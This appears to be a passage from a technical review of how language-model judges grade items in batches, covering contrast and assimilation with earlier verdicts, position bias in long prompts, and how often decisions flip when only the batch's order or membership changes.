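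Yao and colleagues then removed the verdicts and left only the facts. DeepSeek approved the request in all six attempts beside the weaker claims, and in none beside stronger ones, such as a stay with no hot water at all in winter. The facts produced contrast. The same two comparisons over all 65 requests, with seven models, gave these changes in the approval rate:

| Model | Past verdicts changed from "deny" to "approve" | Past facts changed from weak claims to strong ones, no verdicts shown |
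|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39 points | −24 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28 | −22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11 | −27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 (no clear effect) | −19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23 | −20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +4 (no clear effect) | −13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3 (no clear effect) | −27 |

Every model showed contrast with the facts. Only some followed the verdicts, and the largest Claude and GPT models did not. With a second set of near-copies, GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly away from the verdicts. The requests were close calls for DeepSeek in particular, so the other models might respond differently to requests that are close calls for them.

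If a judge grades a batch competently, strong answers would mostly get high grades, so both influences would act at once. DeepSeek approved 40% of requests after strong claims that had been approved and 32% after weak claims that had been denied. Contrast with the earlier claims nearly cancelled out assimilation to the earlier verdicts, which was slightly stronger. A model that ignores the verdicts would show only the contrast.

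Both effects also depended on how similar the past cases were to the current one. When DeepSeek saw near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the effect of the verdicts fell from 40 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. The contrast fell from 30 points to 17 but was still clear. In a batch of assorted items, the earlier texts should therefore matter more than the earlier verdicts, and the net result should be contrast. The proposals, and the comments, meals and code in Temkit's conversations, fit this pattern.

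Assimilation seems to need an earlier judgment about the same thing, or nearly the same thing. Kapetanovic and colleagues found it when a prompt included an earlier score for the answer being graded. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, found something similar when GPT-4o read several reviews of one paper and decided whether to accept it. The first reviewer's score had a weight of 0.255 in the model's decisions and 0.193 in those of human committees. That comparison covers only 50 papers, with one verdict on each, so it is weak evidence that a first grade influences the grades of other answers.

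It is less certain that a judge's own verdicts have the same effect as recorded ones. In a separate test with invented policies, the effect on DeepSeek was between 41 and 46 points whether the past decisions appeared in the user's message, in output from a software tool, or in the model's own earlier messages. However, the model had not made any of those decisions. Xie and Alanwar tested a judge's own verdicts in batches of 25 unrelated items. When they replaced the verdicts the model had already written with verdicts from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions changed. When they instead replaced the texts of the neighbouring items with texts from another batch, 9% to 26% changed. Both therefore influence decisions in real batches, but these rates do not show in which direction.

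### Streaks, quotas and scales

A judge might also produce contrast because it tends to avoid long runs of the same verdict. GPT-4 showed this tendency when it made up sequences of coin flips for *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024). It switched between heads and tails too often, and each flip had a strong negative correlation with the one before. A judge with the same tendency would tend to write "reject" after "accept", whatever the next proposal contained.

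A judge with a quota of accepting about two thirds of the proposals would become stricter as its acceptances accumulated, so verdicts from much earlier in the batch would also affect its decisions. In the experiment with proposals, Gemini responded only to the last verdict, which looks more like alternation than a quota. Claude responded to the last three, which is closer to a quota but still few verdicts for a batch of 30. Neither alternation nor a quota can explain the contrast that Yao and colleagues found, because it appeared when the prompt contained no verdicts.

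The grading scale does not explain the differences between studies either, since contrast appeared both with relevance scores from 0 to 3 and with plain acceptance or rejection. But a scale with many points may add another cause of contrast, because a judge that sees several items can spread its scores to reflect the differences between them.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, observed this with sums of money instead of answers. They asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts up to £12. When GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate prompt, even small sums received strong ratings. In the fitted curves, a £10 win scored only about one and a half times as high as a £1 win. When the models rated all the amounts together, the ratio was between seven and ten, close to the actual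 ratio of ten. When the models could see their earlier ratings but not the later amounts, the results fell in between. If judges treat answers the same way, a decent answer that looks impressive alone would lose points beside an excellent one, and the lower grade might be more accurate.

None of these experiments had a judge grade rival answers to one question while varying only the strength of the first answer. The search passages are the closest match, and they mostly showed contrast, but only in models from 2024 or earlier. Rival answers may also be more alike than those passages were, and the past cases suggest that earlier verdicts have more influence when the items are similar. With a small judge, a high grade on the first answer could therefore offset the contrast, as it did for DeepSeek. The largest models in that experiment were not pulled towards earlier verdicts, so a strong first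 answer is more likely to lower the later grades they give.

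## Do current models still lose the middle of a long batch?

A judge given a long batch might also fail to properly use some of the answers. The usual worry is about the answers in the middle, and it comes from an experiment on finding facts rather than grading.

### The original experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained one question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which held the answer. The other passages were close to the subject, because a search system had picked the most relevant ones that lacked the answer. The researchers moved the useful passage through the prompt and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer. With 20 passages, two of the models scored as follows:

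| Place of the useful passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling 22 points when the answer moved from first place to tenth. With the answer in tenth place among 20 passages, the model did worse than it did with no passages at all, when it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly. Claude-1.3's curve was much shallower, with a difference of only 4.2 points between its best and worst places.

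Position still mattered when Liu and colleagues replaced the other passages, which were very similar to the useful one, with random Wikipedia passages. Every model became more accurate, so the similarity may explain some of the errors. They also tried a simpler task, looking up one random string in a long list. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect wherever the string was, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst when it was in the middle. Putting the request both before and after the list nearly solved the lookup task, but the same change hardly affected how accuracy varied with position on the Wikipedia questions.

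The curve does not always have this shape. The smallest Llama-2 model did better the nearer the useful passage was to the end. *HELMET* (2024), which tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), found that models generally did best with material near the end. In long prompts, they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

### The 2026 retest

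Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with eight newer models. These ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and GPT-5.2. Each prompt again had 20 passages, with the useful one in the same five places as in the table above. The researchers used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst places, with reasoning mode switched off:

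| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English amounts to about ten questions out of 500. Each gap is the highest of five scores minus the lowest, so chance alone would produce a small gap even in a model that treated every position alike. Most of the models still had a mild U-shaped curve, clearest in the smallest model, which suggests that some of the effect remains. Both DeepSeek models also had gaps of more than six points in Arabic.

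Reasoning mode made the two DeepSeek models perform more evenly across the five positions. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting passages. In another 28%, it had not cited the most relevant passage. The rest had no clear explanation.

Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test, because the retest filled its prompts with random passages. The older models were sensitive to position even with random passages, so this is unlikely to explain all of it. But a batch of answers to one question is more like the harder version from 2023, because the answers are all about the same thing.

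### Finding a fact is not the same as grading

In these tests, the model needs one passage and can ignore the other 19. A judge that grades 25 answers has to use all of them and attach each grade to the right label. If it overlooks half of an answer, it still writes a grade, and nothing in the output shows the omission.

A model that can find a fact anywhere in its prompt may therefore still be a poor batch grader. It could grade the first answer more leniently, or mark the twelfth down because the eleventh was excellent, even if it missed nothing in any of the answers.

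A poor result on retrieval does not prove that a model will grade badly either. The model has to work out which passage matters in a retrieval test, but in batch grading the label gives the location, since the grade for c12 depends on the text that follows "c12". The batch may also be shorter. The 20 Wikipedia passages came to about 3,000 tokens, more than 25 one-sentence answers usually take up.

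The two problems also affect the grades differently. Suppose good answers average 2.4 in the first slot and poor ones 0.6. If the averages in a middle slot are 1.6 and 1.4, the judge can barely tell good answers from poor ones there, and the middle is lost. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, the judge is stricter in that slot but separates the answers as well as before. A tester needs to know which answers were good to distinguish these cases, because the average over all the answers in a slot is not enough.

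### Errors in the middle of a long text

Some recent tests combine the two tasks by asking a judge to find a flaw in one long answer. In *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers put false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer and true or harmless counterparts at the same places in another copy. The judge should prefer the second copy. GPT-4o did so less reliably when the error was in the middle than near the start or end, and it generally became less accurate as the answers grew longer. The reward model Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B was less sensitive to length and did best with errors near the end.

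*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern when models, nearly all of them small or old, searched for planted errors in Chinese financial documents. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored 22.7 on errors in the first third of a document, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 in the last. The middle was the worst part for six of the nine models and settings. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored best there, and Qwen3-14B without reasoning did better the later the error came.

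*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides evidence on how newer judges handle long inputs, but not on how position within an input affects them. It compared 14 decision models with GPT-5.6 and other text-writing judges. On ordinary tests, five of the decision models matched GPT-5.6 when it did not reason, but on long inputs even the strongest were 10 to 12 points behind it. Failed calls may explain part of that gap, because some long inputs exceeded the limits of two decision models and Subramanian counted those failures as wrong answers.

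Longer material does not always make judging harder. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared six datasets and found that the relationship between length and accuracy varied by dataset. On one, some judges were more accurate with longer outputs.

### Scores by slot

*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence from batch grading itself. In the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3 and Amazon Nova Pro scored the relevance of search passages from 0 to 3, returning only the scores. For each query, a search engine supplied 90 passages in order of likely relevance. The models scored them one at a time, in three batches of 30, or all in one prompt.

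The researchers shuffled the passages 15 times and compared the average scores of relevant and irrelevant passages in each slot. In batches of 30, the models told the two apart about equally well from start to finish. In batches of 90, they could hardly tell them apart towards the end, and GPT-4o also had a clear dip in the middle.

A second test kept the passages in the search engine's order and compared their batch scores with the scores they received alone. GPT-4o's batch scores were close to its one-by-one scores, and only slightly higher at the front and end of the batch. Claude Sonnet and Nova Pro scored passages far lower in the batch than alone, except at the very front. When the researchers split the list into batches of 30, scores could jump at the start of each new batch. The 31st passage is usually no better than the 30th, but it could score higher because it was the first in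 its prompt.

Korikov and colleagues then sorted the passages by score and measured the quality of the ranking with NDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. On a private collection of legal documents, the search engine's own order scored 37.2%. One round of scoring gave these results:

| How the model saw the 90 passages | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3 | Nova Pro |
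|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 44.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% |
| Three batches of 30, search order | 43.6% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| Three batches of 30, each shuffled | 40.4% | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| One batch of 90, search order | 43.5% | 37.7% | 41.9% |
| One batch of 90, shuffled | 29.0% | 26.4% | 32.7% |

When the passages were in search order, the models appeared to rank a batch of 90 almost as well as smaller batches. After shuffling, all three models ranked the passages worse than the search engine had. On two public collections, shuffling the large batch lowered scores by 9.6 to 13.1 points.

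The likely reason is that the search engine had already put the best passages at the front, where the models judged well or scored generously. A bias towards the front then helps the ranking, and poor judgment further down does little harm. Shuffling moves relevant passages into positions where the models can barely identify them as relevant. A developer who tests a batch grader only on lists already roughly sorted by relevance will therefore overestimate how well it works.

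Averaging over many shuffles recovered much of the loss for GPT-4o. With 15 scores per passage, the quality of its ranking on shuffled batches of 90 rose from 29.0% to 45.1%, but Claude Sonnet's rose only from 26.4% to 28.4%. The best result came from shuffling all the passages and splitting them into new batches of 30 each time, which raised GPT-4o from 43.8% with one score per passage to 51.3% with 15. One-by-one scoring improved only from 44.9% to 46.8% with 15 repeats.

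The same models did much worse when they had to write a ranking instead of scores. GPT-4o's ranking of 90 shuffled legal passages scored 9.4%. The models often returned the same sequence of slots for different shuffles, as if they had ignored the text. The drop is surprising because the gap was large even in batches of 30, where GPT-4o got 13.9% when it ranked shuffled passages and 44.5% when it scored them. A problem with the ranking prompt could be part of the cause.

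Newer models also lose accuracy when the list is shuffled, though by very different amounts. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) had models choose among passages in a single request and scored the results with NDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, shuffling lowered Perplexity v1.2's score by 0.130, from 0.787 to 0.657, below the 0.679 of a plain keyword search. Drex Max v1.1 lost 0.049. On another group of test sets, GPT-6 Luna did better after shuffling, partly because it refused fewer queries.

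A ranking score can also stay steady while individual grades change. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, trained five scorers that were within 0.010 of one another on the same measure. They then reordered the passages and checked which ones scored above a fixed threshold. The overlap between the sets that passed ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the scorers, where 1 means identical sets. The even results in batches of 30 therefore do not show that each passage kept its score.

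### A lost middle or a special first slot?

For batches of 25 to 30 short items, the evidence points more to a special first slot than to a lost middle. One sign is the jumps at the start of each batch of 30. Xie and Alanwar found another in batches of 25 unrelated items, which five small models judged for harm or graded as science answers. When they kept some items in place and reordered the others, 4.0% of decisions changed in the first slot, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th. The last slot was about as unsteady as the middle ones, though it should have been steadier if the middle were the problem.

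Unlike later grades, the first grade can't be influenced by verdicts the model has already written. This may explain why the first grade is steadier, but not why it is sometimes higher. Whether it is higher or lower also depends on the judge. In Li and Ding's experiment with research proposals, Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more lenient with the first item, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly stricter.

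The 2026 retest also suggests that position bias depends on the task. When Li and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions with the correct option always in the same position, accuracy was generally highest when that position was first, and there was no U-shaped curve. The gap between the best and worst positions was 8.1 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2 when they answered directly in English. The first option was always labeled A, so this could partly be a preference for the label.

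A model's preference for early items can become extreme in a very long list. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked promising materials from a list of candidates and chose almost none beyond the first 100. Gemma 4 31B chose from more of the list, and the effect was much weaker in small batches. However, this task differs from grading because a model picking a few candidates can stop once it has found enough, while grading covers every answer.

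Current models may still lose the middle of very long batches. GPT-4o did so with 90 passages, totaling up to 24,000 words, and with long single answers. GPT-5.2's retrieval accuracy barely varied with position, which makes such a severe loss less likely in current large models, but that test used only 20 passages. None of these studies measured how well a large model from 2026 distinguishes good answers from poor ones at each position in a long batch.

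## How many grades change when only the batch changes?

A judge can treat every slot in a batch about equally and still grade an answer differently when the rest of the batch changes. Xie and Alanwar measured how often this happens when a judge rates social-media comments for harm, marks school science answers against a reference answer, or guesses the star ratings of customer reviews from their text.

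### Two thousand items in random batches

The five main judges were open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each graded 2,000 items of each kind, first one at a time and then in three random partitions. Each partition divided the 2,000 items into 80 batches of 25, so an item usually got a new slot and almost entirely new neighbours each time. The judges always wrote their most likely output, so random sampling could not change a grade.

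The flip rates count only grade changes that reverse a yes-or-no decision. A comment counted as harmful at level 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, a science answer passed only if the judge graded it CORRECT, and a review counted as positive at four stars or more.

Almost any change to a prompt alters a few verdicts, so Xie and Alanwar also measured the effects of three trivial changes. They renamed the labels in front of the items, reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel, which causes tiny numerical differences. The table gives the share of decisions that differed between two random partitions, with the largest effect of a trivial change in brackets. The last four judges are larger models from a follow-up without star ratings.

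| Judge | Harmful comments | Science answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | |
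| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | |

Grading comments and science answers in a new batch changed about one in seven of the smaller models' decisions and one in ten of the larger models' decisions. These rates are at least two to three times the effect of the largest trivial change.

Star ratings were much steadier. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar decided to call the effect general only if the excess over the trivial changes was at least 2 points, even at the low end of its margin of error, for at least three of the five models. All five met this threshold on science answers, but none did on star ratings. The written rating still changed for 16% to 21% of reviews, which would matter to a developer who needs the exact rating, but most of these changes were between neighbouring ratings on the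 same side of the four-star line.

Larger models are less sensitive to trivial changes, but this advantage only partly carries over to batches. In an earlier run on harmful comments, renaming the labels changed 24.2% of single-item decisions for Qwen3-1.7B, 3.2% for Qwen3-4B and 1.1% for Qwen3-8B. Moving from single items to batches changed 24.0%, 12.9% and 12.8% of decisions, respectively. A developer who tests a judge only by renaming labels could therefore wrongly conclude that it is stable.

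### Order, slot and membership

A new random batch changes an item's slot, the other items graded with it and the order of those items, all at once. To separate these effects, Xie and Alanwar built more batches that changed only some of the three. The last column shows the results for Qwen3-8B on science answers, averaged over the partitions.

| Change to the batch | Slot | Membership | Order of neighbours | Decisions changed |
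|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only the neighbours | Same | Same | New | About 7.5% |
| Shuffle the whole batch | New | Same | New | 11.5% |
| Keep the slot, replace the neighbours | Same | New | New | 10.1% |
| New random batch | New | New | New | 12.1% |

A new random batch differs from a full shuffle only in which items it contains, so membership accounts for 0.6 points (12.1 − 11.5). Keeping an item's slot while replacing its neighbours lowers the figure from 12.1 to 10.1, so the slot accounts for 2.0 points. The order of the neighbours accounts for about 7.5 points. The last 2 points are an interaction, meaning that the effect of particular neighbours depends on the item's slot.

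Subtracting flip rates works here because of how they relate to variance. If an item passes in a share p of all possible batches, its result differs between two random batches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the decision. The slot, the membership and the order are drawn independently in random batches, so the variance is exactly the sum of separate parts.

Across the five smaller models and the two harder tasks, the flips divided as follows:

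| Source of the change | Average share of flips | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 73% | 62% to 80% |
| Slot | 12% | 5% to 17% |
| Membership | 8% | 0% to 14% |
| Interaction of slot and membership | 7% | −2% to 16% |

(A true share cannot be negative. The −2% reflects sampling error.)

Reordering the neighbours changes both which of them come before the item and which verdicts the judge has already written when it reaches the item. The share for order includes both effects, as well as numerical noise, which changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions by itself.

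The membership share is small and was hard to measure. The measure that Xie and Alanwar had chosen in advance overstated it by giving too much weight to the first slot, where grades are unusually steady. With corrected weights, membership passed the test they had set under some estimation methods but not others. A follow-up that graded every batch in nine different orders gave clearer evidence. It measured shifts in the judge's underlying score instead of flips, and membership accounted for 11% to 22% of those shifts, clearly more than zero for every model and task. The membership effect matters because reshuffling a batch and taking a vote cannot remove it.

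Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, found a similar split with search passages for a single query. They gave their judge, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained for the task, one relevant passage among nine others and asked it to pick out everything relevant. They repeated this 30 times per query and measured the variance in the verdict on that passage. The variance was 0.062 even when the prompt stayed identical, because this judge did use random sampling. It rose to 0.103 when they shuffled the ten passages and to 0.113 when they also replaced the other nine. Shuffling therefore added about four times as much variance as replacing the other passages. The judge recognised the relevant passage 27% or 28% of the time in all three cases, so the average doesn't show this difference.

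When a model grades search passages, it may be reasonable for neighbouring passages to influence a grade. Huang and colleagues use the example of a question about sea otters' role in kelp forests. A passage about sea urchins destroying kelp looks irrelevant until another passage explains that otters keep urchins in check. This reasoning doesn't apply to answers from different students to different science questions.

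### Smaller batches and confident verdicts

Using smaller batches reduces the disagreement only a little. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, the judges gave 9% to 16% of comments and science answers a different decision in batches of five, the smallest size tested, than when they graded each item alone. The range was 11% to 20% in batches of 25 and 12% to 23% in batches of 50.

A judge's confidence only weakly predicts which decisions will change. Xie and Alanwar classed a decision as uncertain if the judge gave a pass a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 when it saw the item alone. Between two partitions, 14% to 38% of the uncertain decisions changed, as did 6% to 21% of the confident ones. The decision on the student's answer about the range of tolerance was one of the confident ones.

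The difficulty of the task is a better guide to how many decisions change. AUROC, a common measure of a judge's accuracy, is the chance that an item people labelled positive gets a higher grade than one they labelled negative, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The five judges reached 0.96 on star ratings, where few decisions changed, and 0.72 to 0.83 on the other two tasks.

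### Why accuracy hides the changes

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers in two different batches and gets 30 wrong each time. Its accuracy is 70% in both. If 20 of the errors are the same, 10 answers were wrong only in one batch and 10 only in the other, so 20 decisions changed. The general formula is:

flip rate = errors in batch A + errors in batch B − 2 × errors in both

With 30 errors each time, anywhere from 0 to 60 decisions could have changed. Xie and Alanwar's judges made errors on 20% to 38% of decisions, so even the most accurate judge could have had a flip rate of 41% with no change in accuracy.

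In the experiment, grading in batches instead of one item at a time changed the AUROC of the five smaller models by between −0.033 and +0.010. A change of that size would pass most validation tests. For the four larger models, batching raised the AUROC on harmful comments by 0.011 to 0.057, because they had rated many comments at the same level when grading them one at a time. Batching would have looked better in a test against human labels, although 8% to 15% of the decisions depended on the batch.

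Comparing pass rates can also miss changes in individual grades. GLM-4-9B flagged 48% of comments as harmful both alone and in batches, but 16% of the comments got a different grade. Gemma-4-E4B's rate fell from 49% alone to 31% in batches. In the earlier run, among comments that targeted a race, Gemma's rate fell from 58% alone to 35% in batches, while GLM's rose from 49% to 55%.

Studies that recommend batching have mostly judged it by accuracy. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of up to 1,000. Six of the models stayed within 2 points of their single-item accuracy in batches of up to 100. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches. Pipal and colleagues argue that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most models, partly because the added error is smaller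 than the disagreement between their human coders, which ranged from 6% to 21%.

That comparison is between a net change and a gross one. A 2-point loss of accuracy is what remains after errors and corrections cancel out, whereas disagreement between coders counts every label on which they differ. The matching figure for a model is its flip rate, the share of labels that change when only the batch changes. A flip rate of 11% to 22% would be about as large as the human disagreement. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so their accuracy figures cannot show how many labels would have changed with different batches.

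Very high accuracy does limit the flip rate, though. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 abstracts for a medical review on stem cell treatment after heart attacks. In batches of 100, GPT-5 recognised 97% of the relevant papers and 98% of the irrelevant ones, so it was wrong on about 2% of all papers. By the formula above, at most about 4% of its decisions could change if a different shuffle left its accuracy the same. The true rate is unknown because Fagerberg and colleagues also kept the papers in one order.

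Even on that task, accuracy changed with batch size for some models. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant papers in batches of 200 but only 48% in batches of 400. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% when it saw papers one at a time and 98% in batches of 200.

### Small shifts in score, many changed decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the high flip rates with a threshold model. They assume that the judge gives each answer a hidden score and passes those that score above a fixed threshold. Part of the score comes from the answer itself and part from its context, meaning its slot and the neighbouring answers. Both parts follow a normal distribution.

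Let D be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the context. The scores of one answer in two random batches then have a correlation of 1 − D. If the pass line is at the median, so that half of all answers pass, the probability of two different decisions is:

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π

If the context contributes 1% of the variance, the flip rate is arccos(0.99)/π, or 4.5%. If it contributes 10%, the rate is 14.4%. When the context's share of the variance, D, is small, the flip rate is close to √(2D)/π, so it grows roughly in proportion to the square root of D.

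Only answers near the grade boundary can cross it, so a context that typically moves scores twice as far puts about twice as many answers within reach of the boundary, but it contributes four times the variance. This makes flips hard to eliminate. Reducing the context's share of the variance from 10% to 2.5% removes three quarters of the variance it contributes but only about half of the flips, which fall from 14.4% to 7.1%.

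AUROC changes far less, because in this model it falls in proportion to the variance itself. If the context contributes 10% of the variance among answers with the same human label, an AUROC that would be 0.80 without the context's influence drops by only about 0.012.

For the five smaller judges, the estimated share was 6% to 24% on comments and science answers. On star ratings it was below 1%, but that still changed 3% to 4% of decisions.

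Xie and Alanwar tested the model on patterns they had not used to fit it. One was the share of items whose decision changed at least once across six batches. That share ranged from 24.5% to 49.9% depending on the judge and task, and the model's predictions were off by 0.4 percentage points on average. Over fifteen batches, the model underpredicted the share by 1.8 points. The context probably affects some items more than others, but the model treats the effect as the same for every item.

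### Screening papers for a review

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) compared single-item grading with batches of 20 on a practical task, screening papers for systematic reviews. A systematic review collects every study that meets set criteria, so someone first has to screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts. The study used five published reviews in software engineering, with 300 to 2,048 candidate papers each. The papers in a batch were all candidates for the same review, so they had more in common than assorted science answers, but they did not compete with one another.

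Depending on the review, 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions changed, as did 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. By comparison, adding a sentence to the single-item prompt about the expected share of relevant papers changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama's decisions.

Hida and colleagues scored the results with F2, a measure that punishes a missed paper more than a wrongly included one:

F2 = 5 × found / (5 × found + 4 × missed + wrongly included)

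In one review of 2,048 papers, of which 71 were relevant, batching raised Llama's F2 from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions changed for the worse and only 29 for the better. Llama added 101 papers to its list, 29 relevant and 72 irrelevant, and dropped 13, all of them relevant. F2 rose because the list gained 16 relevant papers overall, so a researcher who saw only the score would not know that 13 had been dropped.

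Whether batching made the judges include more papers or fewer varied with the share that was relevant:

| Relevant papers in the review | Llama: change in share included | Llama: change in F2 | GPT-5-mini: change in share included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.092 | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.096 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.034 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +0.043 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −0.101 | −11.0 |

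Llama included more papers in reviews where few were relevant and far fewer in the review where about half were. In that review, 78 of the 300 papers went from included to excluded and only 2 went the other way. Hida and colleagues suggest that a judge that sees 20 papers at once may move towards a middling inclusion rate. This is a guess, because only one review had a high share of relevant papers. Stating the true share in the batch prompt did not correct the shift and changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions.

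The study used one arrangement of the papers and ran each condition once. It therefore shows how much grades differ between batch and single-item grading, but not how much they differ from one batch to another. Some of the changes could come from the different wording of the two prompts, although the added sentence made little difference to Llama's grades, which suggests that they were not very sensitive to wording.

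### Closed models and rival answers

Xie and Alanwar's main experiment tested only open-weight models of at most 32 billion parameters, on batches of unrelated items. It used one output format, in which the judge wrote all 25 grades in a single structured answer. Other evidence covers some of the conditions it did not test.

The effect does not depend on that output format, since Xie and Alanwar first noticed it in Jev 1.13, a closed decision model that writes no text. On two sets of Chinese comments, grading 16 comments per request instead of one changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions. Sending the same batches again changed only 1.7% and 1.5%.

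Decision models can answer several questions about a single text without one question affecting the answer to another. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 openly released decision models by changing which other questions were in the request. For 19 of them, the answers stayed the same within a small tolerance. The other two read all the questions together. This does not contradict the result with the comments, because Feng kept the text fixed and varied only the questions about it.

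For rival answers to one prompt, the closest evidence comes from Frohmann and colleagues. They had judges score several responses together, then used the scores to pick one good and one bad response, as a developer would when preparing data to train another model. When GPT-5.4 judged the same responses in two random orders, the chosen pair differed 49% of the time. GPT-5.4 often gave equal scores, and this figure comes from breaking ties with a rule that ignored the order. The rate was 85% when ties went to the earlier response. Qwen3-4B, without any extra training, chose a different pair 88% of the time.

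These rates are not comparable with the 6% to 22% for single decisions, because a pair changes if either member does, and close rivals can trade places after a tiny shift in score. Batch membership also stayed the same, so the rates reflect only order and slot. No study has yet repeated the full separation of order, slot and membership with rival answers or with one of the largest closed models.

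## Why can the model not keep the answers apart?

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, choosing each token based on the whole prompt and everything it has already written. The usual design, a decoder-only transformer, has no separate workspace for each answer it grades.

Suppose the batch has 25 answers. When the model reaches the twelfth grade, the text before it contains all 25 answers and eleven finished grades, and any of this can affect the next digit. Xie and Alanwar write the probability of the whole list of grades as a product:

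p(y | x) = p(y₀ | x) × p(y₁ | x, y₀) × … × p(y₂₄ | x, y₀, …, y₂₃)

Here x is the text of all 25 answers, and y₀ to y₂₄ are their grades. If the grades were separable, the factor for each grade would depend only on the instructions and that one answer. In the formula, a grade can also depend on the other answers in x (the text route) and on the grades the judge has already written (the verdict route).

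The text of earlier answers also affects the model before it starts grading. When the model processes the twelfth answer, it draws on the eleven above, so its internal representation of the twelfth already depends on them.

The formula shows only that the neighbours can influence a grade. A model could have learned to ignore them, so Xie and Alanwar tested both routes directly.

### Changing the texts and the grades separately

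The experiment used the five smaller judges from the tests of random batches. For each task, the researchers put each of 200 target items among 24 random neighbours, once in the 13th slot and once in the last. They let the judge write its grades, stopped it just before the target's digit, edited the text before it and read the probabilities for the next digit. With no edit, the procedure reproduced the judge's original grade in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases.

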